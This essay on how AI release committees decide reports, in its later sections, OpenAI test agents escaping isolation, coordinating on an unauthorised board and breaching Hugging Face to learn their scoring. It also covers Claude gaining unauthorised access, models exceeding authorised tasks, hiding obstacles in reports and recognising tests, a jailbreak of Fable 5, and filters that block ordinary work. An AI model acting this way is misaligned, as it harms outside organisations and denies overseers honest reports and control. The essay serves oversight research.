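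This is the best argument for mixing disciplines. If two people from the same field have a correlation of 0.5 and two people from different fields have one of 0.1, three people from three fields have a typical error of 63%. That is better than nine people from one field, and better even than an unlimited number of them. (The correlations are invented, and nobody seems to have measured them for AI reviewers.)

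The formula covers only errors that vary from person to person. If everyone on the committee underestimates the risk by half, their average will too, whatever *n* and *r* are. The virologists who forecast the results of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed, and asking another hundred would probably have produced a similar answer.

Averaging can also make an estimate worse. Suppose a biologist's typical error on a laboratory question is 1 and a lawyer's is 3, and the errors are independent. The average of their answers has a typical error of √(1² + 3²)/2 ≈ 1.6, so the committee would do better to use the biologist's answer alone. The lawyer may be the best person to ask about other questions, such as whether the company can cut off a customer who breaks its rules.

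### How many votes it should take to stop a release

Some committees vote instead of averaging their members' scores, and the voting rule then works like the cutoff on a risk score. Suppose each of nine members, judging independently, would flag 70% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones.

| Votes needed to flag a model | Dangerous models flagged | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nearly 100% | 87% |
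| 3 | 99.6% | 26% |
| 4 | 97% | 9% |
| 5 | 90% | 2% |
| 9 | 4% | Almost none |

A committee that decides by simple majority misses fewer dangerous models and stops fewer harmless ones than any one member would. Giving every member a veto catches nearly every dangerous model but also stops most of the harmless ones. The committee is almost useless if it can stop a release only by unanimous vote.

The best rule depends on the losses from the two errors. If there is a 3% chance that a model is dangerous, and the loss is 540 for releasing a dangerous model and 10 for withholding a safe one, flagging a model on four votes gives the lowest expected loss. That loss is 1.2, compared with 1.8 for a majority. If the loss from releasing a dangerous model is only 90, five votes is best. A company that has never thought about this will probably default to a majority, which may be too lenient for the worst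 harms. A committee helps less when its members tend to make the same mistakes, and if they all made exactly the same ones, it would be no better than one person.

### Facts that only one member knows

A committee can't use what its members know unless they tell one another. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus tested whether groups share information this way by asking groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. In some groups, every student received the facts that made a weaker candidate look good, but each received only some of the facts in favour of the best candidate. Each student was therefore likely to start out preferring the wrong candidate, although the group together had enough information to choose the best one. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

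Groups often fail the test. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 such studies from 25 years of research in a 2012 meta-analysis. They found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information.

Part of the reason is probability. If each of five members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, the group has an 83% chance of hearing a fact that all five know, but a 30% chance of hearing one that only one member knows. Groups also tend to stay with the option that most members preferred before they met, according to *Quality of group decisions by board members*.

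A release committee could easily face a hidden profile. For example, all its members may have read a test report with reassuring scores. One of them also knows that the model refused many of the questions, another has seen a new tool that would make the model much more capable, and a third knows that some suppliers of synthetic DNA don't screen their customers. Each fact alone seems minor, and the members may spend most of the meeting discussing the scores.

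Real committees differ from the experiments in ways that should help them. Many of the studies used students, who had a short meeting and no chance to look anything up, and the researchers had arranged the facts to mislead them. Members of a release committee know one another's fields and can ask for more evidence.

But their task is harder in another respect, because it depends on judgement. Collins, in *Group deliberation*, distinguishes matters of judgement, such as forecasts, from problems whose answer can be demonstrated. A member who has solved a puzzle can prove the solution to the others, but nobody can prove that a model has a 3% chance of causing an epidemic, so a member who is right may still lose the argument.

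One remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the option the group prefers. In an experiment described in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed the problem freely. They also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. The paper recommends the technique only for teams used to criticising one another's ideas, and warns that it may help less when the hidden profile is stronger.

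### What discussion does to the answer

The Delphi method avoids some of these problems because experts first answer separately. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and about the same in two. They were also more accurate than a simple average of separate answers in 12 of 16 studies, less accurate in two and about the same in two. Many of the studies used students and questions with known answers, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well specialists would judge a new danger.

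Grant review is closer to a release committee's work, because specialists read a long technical file and score it under uncertainty. In a 2017 study, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues recruited experienced reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and had four panels score the same applications. After discussion, members of each panel agreed more with one another, but the panels agreed less with each other. SaferAI saw the same pattern in its two groups of cybersecurity experts, which disagreed more with each other after separate discussions. Agreement within one committee is therefore poor evidence that another committee would reach the same decision.

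Some panels do agree closely. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* examined a European Union programme in which usually three experts assess each proposal separately and then meet. The separate scores were close to one another and to the final score, perhaps partly because most of the proposals were good.

The largest dataset comes from Norway. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four funders. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications, rather than from things such as who the reviewers were. Researchers commonly call a reliability of 0.75 good. The averages for the four funders were between 0.50 and 0.65.

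Earlier studies estimated the reliability of a single reviewer's score at 0.17 to 0.37. Reaching a reliability of 0.75 takes 3(1 − *R*)/*R* reviewers, where *R* is the reliability of a single reviewer's score, or 6 to 15 reviewers for each grant application. If AI models are as hard to judge as grant applications, a release committee of three or four people would probably fall well short.

Hesselberg and colleagues found that reviewers' stable personal tendencies accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, so a funder is unlikely to solve the problem by retraining its harshest and most generous reviewers. Much more of the variation was tied to the particular application or was unexplained. Reviewers chosen for their expertise agreed slightly less than general panel members, although the researchers had expected them to agree more. The researchers think clearer criteria and more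 structured reviews are more promising than changing the reviewers, though they expect only small gains. This fits the research on CVSS, where vague metrics seemed to matter more than who did the rating.

Reviewers also agree more often about weak applications than strong ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* applied a hypothetical funding cutoff and found that pairs of reviewers agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best. Agreement on many clear cases can make a process look more reliable than it is for the few difficult ones.

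A committee includes different disciplines to get some disagreement, so if it almost never disagrees, its members may be too similar.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside specialists to vote on some new drugs, but it doesn't always follow their advice. A 2023 study by Daval and colleagues found that from 2010 to 2021 the FDA approved 97% of the drugs that committees supported and about a third of those they opposed. It therefore followed advice to approve more often than advice to refuse. The study can't show whether the FDA or the committees were right when they disagreed, or whether the FDA would have made the same decisions without consulting them.

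Deciding as a group may also lead people to take more risks. *A meta-analysis of whether groups make more risky or more cautious decisions* combined 126 results from 33 articles and found that, overall, groups tended to choose riskier options than individuals, although results over five decades have been mixed.

No published study appears to have tested committees on AI release decisions. A developer could start with a small experiment, giving the same evidence to two separate committees and comparing their decisions. If one cleared a model and the other flagged it, the developer would know that the decision of its usual single committee depends partly on chance.

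### The H5N1 papers

The closest historical parallel may be a dispute over two papers on bird flu. In 2011 Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin, submitted the other to *Nature*. Each had altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human influenza. The question was whether the journals should publish the details, which nobody could take back afterwards.

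The severity of H5N1 was uncertain. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* reports an official count, in January 2012, of 577 confirmed human infections, 340 of them (59%) fatal. Some scientists thought this rate was far too high, because people with mild infections may never have gone to hospital and been tested. Others defended a range of 30% to 80%. Nobody knew whether a virus that spread between ferrets would also spread between people.

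After White House security staff raised concerns, the US health department asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* lists the board's disciplines, which include microbiology, public health, national security, law enforcement and scientific publishing. Members had security clearances and spent hundreds of hours on the two papers.

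In December 2011 all 23 members voted to advise the journals to leave out important details, according to Holtcamp. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) says the board wanted the authors to publish their general conclusions without the methods that would let somebody repeat the work. The government would set up a way for scientists with a legitimate need to see the rest. The board had no legal power over the journals, but they agreed, *Science* on the condition that the government first produce a written plan for access.

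Opinion then shifted in February 2012, when 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication at a World Health Organization meeting. The authors revised their papers and added information, and the US government asked the board to look at the new versions.

The board met on March 29 and 30. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the 18 voting members unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. They also voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific corrections.

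| | Majority on Fouchier's paper | Minority on Fouchier's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Could somebody misuse it soon? | No, because the altered virus didn't seem both highly lethal and able to spread by air | Yes, because it spread by air and seemed as lethal as the original virus |
| Would it help public health? | It may improve surveillance and vaccine planning | Probably not soon, and it may distract from mutations that matter more in nature |
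| What about other countries? | Withholding the details could damage cooperation | Cooperation matters, but the benefits would take time |

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on May 2, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### What the reversal shows

The board unanimously opposed full publication of Kawaoka's paper in December, then unanimously supported it just over three months later. The members weren't necessarily wrong the first time, since they didn't yet have the authors' clarifications. But the reversal shows that a unanimous vote can mean little when everyone has read the same documents, because 23 people can misread unclear documents in the same way.

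The available options had changed as well. Ken Berns, a member of the board, told Holtcamp that officials "couldn't make redaction work", because there was no good international system for passing on the details and no agency wanted to run one. A member could therefore change sides without changing their estimate of the risk. Suppose the member puts the expected loss at 6 for full publication, 3 for a shortened paper with controlled access to the details, and 8 for secrecy. Controlled access is the best choice, but once it is ruled out, full publication is better than secrecy. Reviewers who recommend a staged release of an AI model could have the same problem if the company cannot vet its first users, so they should check whether it can before they vote.

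The members also disagreed about whether the meeting was fair. Michael Osterholm, who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, wrote in a leaked letter that officials had designed the agenda "to produce the outcome that occurred". CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) reports his complaint that the experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work did similar research, so the decision would affect them. He also considered the classified security briefing useless, partly because it left out the danger of careless researchers copying the experiments.

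NIH denied this point by point. NIH official Amy Patterson replied that Osterholm had received the draft agenda a week earlier and sent no comments, and had presented some of the supposedly missing views himself. Other members had called the security briefing thorough, CIDRAP News reported in *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). CIDRAP News belongs to the research centre that Osterholm directed, but it covered both letters in detail. Outsiders can't settle who was right, because much of the evidence was secret.

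The board had a plain conflict of interest, whether or not it changed any votes. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who also voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, points out in *H5N1* (2014) that the director of the agency that had paid for both studies sat on the board as a non-voting member. An agency that has funded research usually wants people to read it. Ehrlich proposed an independent commission that would have its own staff and budget, set its own agenda, and give the funding agency only a limited part in discussing research it had paid for.

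The board's review also came very late, after the experiments were over and the papers were written. Ehrlich thinks somebody should have raised the risk when the scientists were designing the research. An AI company that first consults its committee a week before a launch has already trained the model and may have promised it to customers, so the committee can do little except approve it, delay it or ask for more safeguards.

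### Who reviews releases at AI companies

At OpenAI this is the job of the Safety Advisory Group, whose members are senior staff. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group reads a report on the model's capabilities and either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper testing. If the model has crossed one, the group reads a second report, on the safeguards. It may then recommend release, ask for more evidence or call for stronger safeguards. It can also ask outside experts for an opinion.

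The group only recommends, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The company promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and lets employees ask for a summary. The framework says the group will try to recommend actions that are as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". This makes sense when two safeguards work equally well, but it may put pressure on members to choose the less disruptive one when they aren't sure it works as well.

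It is less clear how the group works now. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on August 18 that the company was revising the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. In the 2025 version, the company had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. The *Financial Times* had also reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

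By November the company required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release. This addresses Ehrlich's complaint about late reviews. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so outsiders can't tell which decisions the group must review.

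In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model didn't quite meet the company's standard for staying within its authorised task and reporting on what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model was better than earlier ones at persisting with difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between that persistence and meeting the standard. The case shows that OpenAI doesn't release every model it finishes, but it doesn't show whether a committee affected the decision.

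Anthropic relies more on its executives and directors. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, large advances in capability need approval from senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors. The company also publishes a risk report every three to six months, and outsiders must review it in certain circumstances. When Anthropic releases a new model between reports, it explains what has changed since the last one.

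Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy has no test that a model must pass before release. Anthropic has to make a strong argument that the risk is acceptable, and it also judges whether the argument is strong. He adds that outside reviews may come too late when the company releases a model every two months. A flexible argument can cover a danger that a fixed list of tests would miss, but someone with the power to reject the argument needs to read it. The policy's critics would have more confidence if that person didn't work for Anthropic.

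Most companies have published even less about risk governance, and their documents often omit who makes the final decision and who can veto it. Stelling and colleagues found that the median company scored 20% on risk governance, although a company that copied the best practice of each of its competitors would score 75%. The median score for having a senior risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Companies have more room to improve by copying one another in governance than in any other area, and doing so needs no new science.

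A list of risks chosen in advance can limit what a committee discusses. OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, treated persuasion as one of four main risks. The company dropped it in April 2025, but it returned in May 2026 as "harmful manipulation" in a document that OpenAI wrote to meet new laws in California and the European Union. Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* argues that the law had changed more than the danger had. A committee that receives no report on manipulation will probably not discuss it, however many disciplines its members come from. Members should be able to add risks to the list.

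Outsiders have begun to get a role. In December 2025, OpenAI planned a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders to advise its staff (Coulton, *OpenAI*, 2025). In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

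An auditor who checks a company's records against its own rules can find a skipped test, but will pass a company that carefully follows a bad rule. Directors on a board committee can change the rule, but they depend on staff for information and have a duty to the company's finances. How much either adds will depend on whether they can see the original test results and what happens when they object.

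### Procedures with some evidence behind them

The best-supported practice is for each member to write down privately, before the meeting, how likely they think serious harm is, how bad it could be and which facts they are relying on. Research on the Delphi method suggests that this usually works better than starting with a discussion. Because groups tend to follow the majority's first preference, the chair should circulate the facts and reasons first and reveal who favours release only later. The chair should also keep the original estimates on file, since members who have moved towards the group may not remember how far they moved.

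Telling everyone who is responsible for what also seems to help. In a 1995 experiment, Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum found that groups discussed more of the facts known to only one member when everybody was told which member was the expert on which candidate. A release committee could make one person responsible for what existing tools can already do, another for how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, and another for whether the safeguards would survive a determined attacker. Each would have to report something that isn't in the shared file, or say that they had found nothing. On a technical question, the chair can give more weight to the member who knows the subject, because the lawyer's guess made the biologist's worse.

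Recording dissent has less experimental support. The devil's advocate study suggests that organised disagreement can improve a decision, but it didn't test written minority opinions. The NSABB's report is a good example of what such an opinion can provide. The minority called Fouchier's paper dangerous because the altered virus seemed as lethal as the original, a claim other scientists could check. Later readers would have learned much less from the 12 to 6 vote alone.

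The evidence for keeping the committee independent of the launch schedule is the weakest, since it comes mostly from people on the losing side of the H5N1 vote and from practice in other industries. Independence is still easy to protect. The committee can choose its own outside experts, hear from somebody who wants the model withheld as well as from the team that built it, and have a chair whose pay doesn't depend on the launch. The company should also decide beforehand what happens if the review isn't finished on time, because if the model is released anyway, anyone who wants that outcome can get it by answering the committee's questions slowly.

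## Checking past decisions and correcting the framework

Committees can find it hard to learn from mistakes in AI release decisions because they may not find out about them. Weather forecasters know by the next day whether it rained, but reviewers who withhold an AI model may never learn whether it was dangerous. If they release it, any harm may take years to appear, and they may not connect it to the model when it does.

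### Which mistakes an outsider can see

In the earlier example of 100 models, reviewers flagged 20, of which 8 were dangerous, and cleared 80, of which 2 were dangerous. Suppose the developers withhold every flagged model and release the rest.

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and withheld | 8 | 12 | At most, that developers withheld 20 models |
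| Cleared and released | 2 | 78 | 80 releases, and any harm that somebody traces to one of them |

The outsider can't see that the 20 withheld models divide into 8 and 12. Even if harm from both missed models came to light, the outsider couldn't tell whether the reviewers had caught none of the dangerous models (0 of 2), nearly all of them (20 of 22, or 91%) or some share in between. The share of flags that were right could be anything from 0% to 100%. And if developers don't announce the models they shelve, the outsider won't know that 20 were withheld.

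Outcomes don't fully reveal which released models are dangerous either. Suppose each of the 2 dangerous ones has a 50% chance of causing harm within a year, and investigators trace half of such harm to the model responsible. Then there is a 56% chance that neither model has been linked to harm after a year, in which case all 80 releases will seem correct.

Developers often release a flagged model with extra safeguards instead of withholding it, which also makes it hard to tell whether the flag was a false alarm. If nothing goes wrong, the safeguards may have stopped an attack, or there may have been no attack to stop.

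Reviewers who learn only from visible mistakes will see missed dangers but few false alarms, so they may keep making the release threshold stricter. Conversely, after a long run of harmless releases with strong filters, a developer may decide it never needed the filters and remove them.

Banks have a similar problem, because they don't learn whether the people they turn down would have repaid a loan. A bank can approve a few of them at random to find out, but nobody should release a model at random if it might help someone start an epidemic. Reviewers can still learn something about a decision to withhold a model when a rival releases an equivalent one, or when the developer later releases the model itself.

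### GPT-2, a withheld model that came out later

The latter happened with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It could continue a piece of text in fluent English, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. The company at first published only a small version. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published a replica.

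With hindsight, the decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model looks like a false positive. From November 2019 anyone could download the model and run it without filters, and nobody seems to have traced serious harm to it. This evidence is unusually good because OpenAI eventually published the same version it had withheld. It isn't conclusive, since people can rarely prove which program wrote a piece of spam. The nine-month delay also gave people time to prepare, for example by building software to detect machine-written text.

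The decision was still defensible given what OpenAI knew in February. The model wrote more fluently than earlier ones, so there was no record of comparable misuse to count, and the staged release delayed researchers' access to the largest version by only a few months. GPT-2 is also a poor reason to dismiss later warnings, because it was far less capable than the models of 2026.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

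Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), less than three months earlier the company had thought that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model of this class.

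On June 12 the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations after the government approved this on June 26, and restored Fable 5 to the public on July 1.

The two sides described the episode very differently.

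| | The government's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| What was the danger? | Hostile users could get around Fable 5's safeguards and misuse it | The jailbreak gave access only to routine defensive work |
| What happened before the order? | Anthropic's chief executive declined to fix or withdraw the model | The government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak |
| Why did the suspension end? | Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity | It trained a better filter and offered the government more access and information |

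The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had used Fable 5 to find software flaws. Amazon's chief executive phoned the Treasury Secretary about it, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). White House adviser David Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the model or take it down. InfoQ (2026) reported that he hoped the company would fix the problem and that Fable would return "as soon as possible".

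Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern, and warned that recalling models over findings like this one would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. Anthropic later gave the same task to weaker models, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, and they also found the flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do that too.

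Anthropic's comparison is the strongest published evidence on either side, because it suggests that the jailbreak gave attackers no uplift. But the company ran the tests itself and had a lot to lose from a long suspension, and the comparison covers only the technique in Amazon's report. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had separately obtained malicious answers from Fable 5 within a few hours. After two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task. According to SiliconANGLE, it wasn't clear whether this work influenced the order.

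The government may also have known things it didn't publish. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* mentions a possible concern that a group linked to China might gain access to Mythos through the jailbreak, but the claim comes from anonymous sources.

Judging by the public evidence, officials probably overestimated how severe Amazon's jailbreak was. They could have checked by giving the same task to older models before acting. Anthropic said on the day of the order that it had already confirmed similar abilities in GPT-5.5 and other models. The original Fable 5 may still have been too dangerous to stay on the market, because somebody might have found a much worse jailbreak.

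### Why Fable 5's later record can't settle the question

Between the government's suspension of the model and its return on July 1, Anthropic added a filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases and promised to share information about serious jailbreaks with the government. If the restored model causes no serious harm, the original might also have been harmless, or these changes might have prevented the harm.

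Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that the original was dangerous, meaning that it had a 50% chance of leading to severe misuse within six months. If it wasn't dangerous, it would have led to none. If the government had allowed the original back unchanged and six months had passed without severe misuse, the 20% would have fallen to

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 11%.

Now suppose the new safeguards stop nine-tenths of severe misuse, so that a dangerous original would become a restored model with only a 5% chance of it. After six quiet months, the 20% falls only to

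(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8) ≈ 19%.

The better the restored model's safeguards work, the less evidence its record provides about the original. The original was on general sale for only three days, so its own record provides little evidence either. The absence of a disaster after July 1 therefore doesn't show that the suspension was a false positive or that it prevented a disaster.

Some costs are easier to observe. Tom Tugendhat, a British member of parliament, complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. Anthropic acknowledges that the new filter flags more harmless requests during routine coding. A columnist for the law firm Steptoe, who had seen Fable 5 refuse ordinary questions about drug patents, found it "even touchier than before" after its return, though that is one user's impression.

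### Harm before any release decision

In July 2026, two OpenAI models caused harm before anyone had decided whether to release them. CBS News reported that during OpenAI's tests, the models broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

METR's investigation, published that August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. (An agent is a copy of a model that uses software tools to carry out a task.) About 700 of the agents joined the attack, and their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test would be scored.

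The 100-model table has no cell for this breach because the reviewers hadn't yet flagged or cleared the models. Withholding both models later would not have prevented it. The mistake was in deciding what controls the test needed. An attack is an obvious risk to plan for when testing how well models attack computers, although hundreds of agents working together may have been harder to foresee.

The breach also shows how long it can take to trace harm. The attack ran from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company worked out on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. Tracing harm to a model that people had downloaded and run on their own machines would be much harder.

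OpenAI then built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in production, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Adding such a test is a sensible way to correct a framework, because reviewers then check for a failure that nobody had measured. But a model that scores 0% may still behave this way. If the test had 100 independent cases, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, and models may meet situations at work that the test doesn't include.

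In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing. It later raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for the risk that its models tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering*. One step on a verbal scale gives little indication of how much the estimated probability changed, but the company did publish the old rating, the new one and the reason for the change.

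Both companies' incidents suggest that reviewers should score a model before its riskiest tests and before staff start using it, as well as before launch. OpenAI now requires a review before internal use. It also paused training of its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

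### The model that OpenAI shelved for its conduct

OpenAI said it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of concerns about how well the model kept to its authorised task and reported on its work. A score based on uplift would miss these problems. A model can exceed its permissions without making any attacker more capable, so reviewers need a separate question about the model's own conduct.

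OpenAI had good reason to be cautious in September, two months after the Hugging Face breach. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. Nobody outside the company can tell whether GPT-6.1 would have caused harm. The successor's record won't show this either, because GPT-6.2 is a different model with different safeguards.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI held GPT-6.1 and its successor to the same standard. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Poor performance on honest reporting was one of OpenAI's two reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. GPT-6.1 may have been much worse at it, or OpenAI may have accepted a result in November that it would have rejected in September.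 The September statement gave no scores, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

Later checks may get harder. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on whether the model hides obstacles from users. According to the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. If that is why it behaved well, any tendency to hide obstacles would appear only after release, so before release reviewers should write down what they expect.

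### Forecasts that somebody can score later

Almost any outcome is compatible with the statement "We judge the risk to be low," so it can never turn out to be wrong. If reviewers instead write "We think there is a 5% chance that somebody traces a serious cyberattack to this model within six months," the outcome can at least count against them.

The Brier score measures how close such forecasts came to the truth. Each forecast is a probability from 0 to 1, and each outcome counts as 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't. The score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The next table shows five forecasts that an invented committee made before a release.

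| Forecast | Probability | Did it happen? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider finds a universal jailbreak within 90 days | 30% | Yes | (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 |
| Somebody traces a serious attack to the model within six months | 5% | No | (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025 |
| The filters block more than 2% of harmless requests | 60% | Yes | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 |
| A rival's model matches its cyber test results within six months | 70% | Yes | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 |
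| The developer tightens access within a year | 10% | No | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |

The errors add up to 0.7525, so the Brier score is about 0.15. A committee that answered 50% to everything would have scored 0.25. The jailbreak forecast accounts for about two-thirds of the total error, but it may still have been reasonable, since events with a 30% chance do happen. If jailbreaks kept appearing after forecasts of 30%, the committee should raise its estimates.

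Brier scores are much less useful for rare disasters. Suppose severe misuse follows 3% of releases, and one reviewer always forecasts 3% while another always forecasts 1%. The second underestimates the danger by a factor of three, but their expected scores differ by only (0.03 − 0.01)² = 0.0004. It would take nearly 1,200 releases for that gap to reach two standard errors. When severe misuse does follow a release, forecasts of 0.1% and 1% receive almost the same penalty (0.998 and 0.980), although the second is ten times as high.

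Reviewers should therefore forecast events that are more common than disasters and would come before one, such as a jailbreak, a failed filter or a theft of credentials. A committee that forecasts jailbreaks well may still forecast epidemics badly, but there is little reason to trust its forecasts of epidemics if its forecasts of jailbreaks are badly wrong.

Like the rest of the record, forecast scores leave out withheld models, because a forecast of what happens "if we release this model" can't be scored unless the developer releases it. A committee can partly make up for this by also forecasting things that will happen either way, such as when a rival will release an equivalent model and what people will then do with it. It should also state which safeguards each forecast assumes. Otherwise, if a forecast of danger leads the developer to add a filter that prevents the harm, the forecast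 may look wrong.

Some developers already make forecasts of this kind. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating the model's deployment on traffic from Codex, the company's coding tool. If OpenAI later published the actual rates of misaligned behaviour next to the forecasts, outsiders could see how well the simulation predicted them.

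### Tripwires that reopen a decision

A forecast alone doesn't oblige anyone to act, so a developer can also set tripwires, which are events named in advance that automatically reopen the decision. For example, a developer might agree to review a release within 24 hours if an outsider demonstrates a universal jailbreak.

How much a tripwire warning should raise the estimated chance of danger depends on how much more often it occurs with dangerous models than with safe ones. In the earlier staged-release example, the model had a 3% chance of being dangerous, and withholding it had the lowest expected cost if that chance was above about 13%. If a warning is ten times as likely when a model is dangerous, it raises the chance from 3% to about 24%, so the developer should withdraw the model. If the warning is only three times as likely, the chance rises to 8.5%, and the developer should keep the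 release limited but needn't withdraw the model.

The dispute over Fable 5 might have gone better with tripwires. Anthropic had said at launch that people would probably find some jailbreaks, and it later pointed out that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on one. As a result, the two sides didn't argue about what a narrow jailbreak justified until after the Amazon report arrived. If they had agreed on June 8 that a jailbroken Fable 5 had to outperform existing models on the same task to justify a recall, they could have spent a day or two running that comparison.

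Anthropic has since promised to start deploying preliminary safeguards as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. The severity scale it drafted after the suspension is supposed to determine which jailbreaks belong in that class.

Most tripwires only tighten access. A developer should also say what would loosen it, such as widely available tools matching the model's capabilities or an audit finding that 95% of blocked requests were harmless. Otherwise, temporary restrictions may last only because nobody has a reason to review them.

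### Using the first stage as a test

A staged release is a test only if the developer decides beforehand what to measure and what result would stop the next stage.

According to Steptoe, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 organisations that the White House had approved. If all 20 had used the model without a serious problem, the rate of serious problems among similar organisations could still have been as high as 14%, by the same calculation as for 20 harmless releases. The list of organisations isn't public, so outsiders also can't judge how similar they were to later customers.

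*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies on June 26, and that Fable 5 returned to the public five days later. Five days is long enough to find out whether a filter blocks too much ordinary work, but probably too short to discover a careful attacker.

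A useful first stage would include paid testers who try to misuse the model in controlled conditions. Their attempts would show how often the safeguards fail. Anthropic has a version of this for Fable 5, a programme that lets security researchers submit possible jailbreaks.

### Incident reports and published reasons

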